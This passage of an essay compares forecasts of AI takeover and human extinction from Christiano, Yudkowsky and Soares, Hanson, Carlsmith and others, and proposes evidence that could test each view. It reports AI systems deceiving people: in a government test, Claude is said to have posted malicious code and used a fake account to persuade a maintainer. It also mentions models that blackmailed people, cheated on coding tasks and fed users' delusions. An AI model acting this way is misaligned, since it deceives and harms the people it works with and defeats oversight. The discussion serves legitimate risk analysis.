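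Carlsmith says that it is convenient to assume people would agree if they thought about their values for long enough, and that nobody has defended this assumption well. He still believes that many people would make much better use of the universe than a paperclip maker, and he suggests being wary of judging anyone by what they would do with unlimited power. If differences between people matter less than Yudkowsky's argument implies, some differences between people and AIs may matter less too.

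Carlsmith is still worried about AI. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to take power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but thinks developers who had to try it with early systems should quickly move to a safer arrangement.

Robin Hanson goes further in defending AIs. In Carlsmith's account, Hanson accuses people who fear AI of treating it as an outsider and wanting too much control over the future. Hanson argues that even if nobody builds a superintelligence, we will be replaced by future humans whose values differ from ours. A Roman senator would probably have found modern Italy appalling. Hanson hopes that law and property, rather than shared values, will protect the living.

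The comparison with descendants works better for the distant future than for the next few decades. Children usually take over as their parents grow old, and most of them want their parents to live. An AI that took the sunlight in 2040 would take it from people who still needed it. Someone could accept all of Hanson's view about succession and still object to that.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

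Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, said in lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible. In the takeover he described, AIs with goals of their own would run the world, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, either in the takeover or soon afterward if nobody kept the Earth habitable. Even if people survived, they would no longer govern themselves.

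Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Paul Christiano told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. In an interview that Patel (2026) published the following week, *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers didn't slow down. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

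Part of his evidence is the speed of recent progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also described a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then used a fake account to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects this behavior to how companies train AI, which rewards a model for a high score whether or not it has helped anyone.

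The warning is consistent with his hope that AIs might be slightly kind. If a takeover is 50% likely within three years and half of takeovers kill billions, the chance of billions of deaths is about 25%. This calculation combines a new estimate with an older one, and the new one assumes development at full speed. Someone can therefore reject the claim that everyone will almost certainly die and still regard AI as the greatest danger most people face.

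### What would count as evidence

The table lists observations that would count against each view.

| | What they expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI built with current methods kills everyone | Very capable AIs keep sparing weaker beings at some cost to themselves, when nobody could punish them |
| Christiano | A high risk of takeover by 2029, with perhaps even odds that it kills billions | Companies race ahead until 2029 and people easily keep control |
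| Nesov | People survive with a tiny share | AIs let people die to save trivial costs, or willingly share the universe |
| Barnett | Owners use aligned AI mostly for themselves | People give away a much larger part of their income as they get richer |
| Carlsmith | Human values may also diverge under extreme power | People from different cultures reach similar values after long reflection |
| Hanson | Descendants come to differ greatly from us with or without AI | Values stay stable over many generations of fast change |

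Christiano's forecast is the easiest to check because its date is near. But it assumes that companies don't slow down, so three uneventful years after a long pause would be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is much harder to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that it fits any behavior by today's AIs. On their account, a model that misbehaves supports the theory, and one that behaves well may only be imitating the nice people in its training data. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is still fair, because a theory about how training shapes AI should predict something about the systems people already train.

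They also dispute the claim that engineers get only one try. There may be many systems between a harmless AI and one that could kill everyone, and engineers can learn from those that can resist control only some of the time. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. This argument is persuasive if AI improves slowly, but less so if Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, because engineers would have little time to learn from the systems in between.

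Yudkowsky and Soares cite, among other evidence, models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and encouraged users' delusions. As Barnett and colleagues point out, people do these things too, so this behavior is poor evidence that AI has alien motives. The same is true of Claude's fake account. But an AI wouldn't need alien motives to be dangerous. A superintelligent human who wanted ordinary things like wealth and status might also take the sunlight.

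A better test would look at how AIs treat beings that can't reward or punish them. Researchers could give a model a long task in which sparing a weaker creature sets the model back a little, and vary the size of the setback. The model would have to believe that nobody was watching, which is getting harder to arrange. Even a good result might not hold for a much more capable AI, so such evidence could weaken Yudkowsky's view but not settle the matter.

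### Facts and values

Suppose that in 2126 AIs own the whole solar system except Earth, which still gets its sunlight and where people live long, comfortable lives. Yudkowsky and Soares would have been factually wrong to expect that an AI built with current methods would not give people even half a billionth of its concern. Nesov would have been right, as would Christiano, who argued that a little kindness is enough.

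They would still disagree about how good that world was. Soares has said he cares mostly about making the future of the universe wonderful, so he would see that world as an enormous loss. Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families survive, and that warnings should therefore be accurate about the chance of death. Barnett would care whether the AIs caused more or less suffering than human owners would have. Hanson could regard the AIs as heirs who had treated their elders decently.

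The disagreement about facts doesn't change their advice much. Greenblatt says it shouldn't make much difference whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, since people would lose control of the future either way. Christiano likewise considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Differences in values matter more to anyone deciding whether to hand the future to AI on purpose. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today might accept a guaranteed gap in the swarm in exchange for a cure for aging, while Soares would be giving up nearly everything he hopes for.
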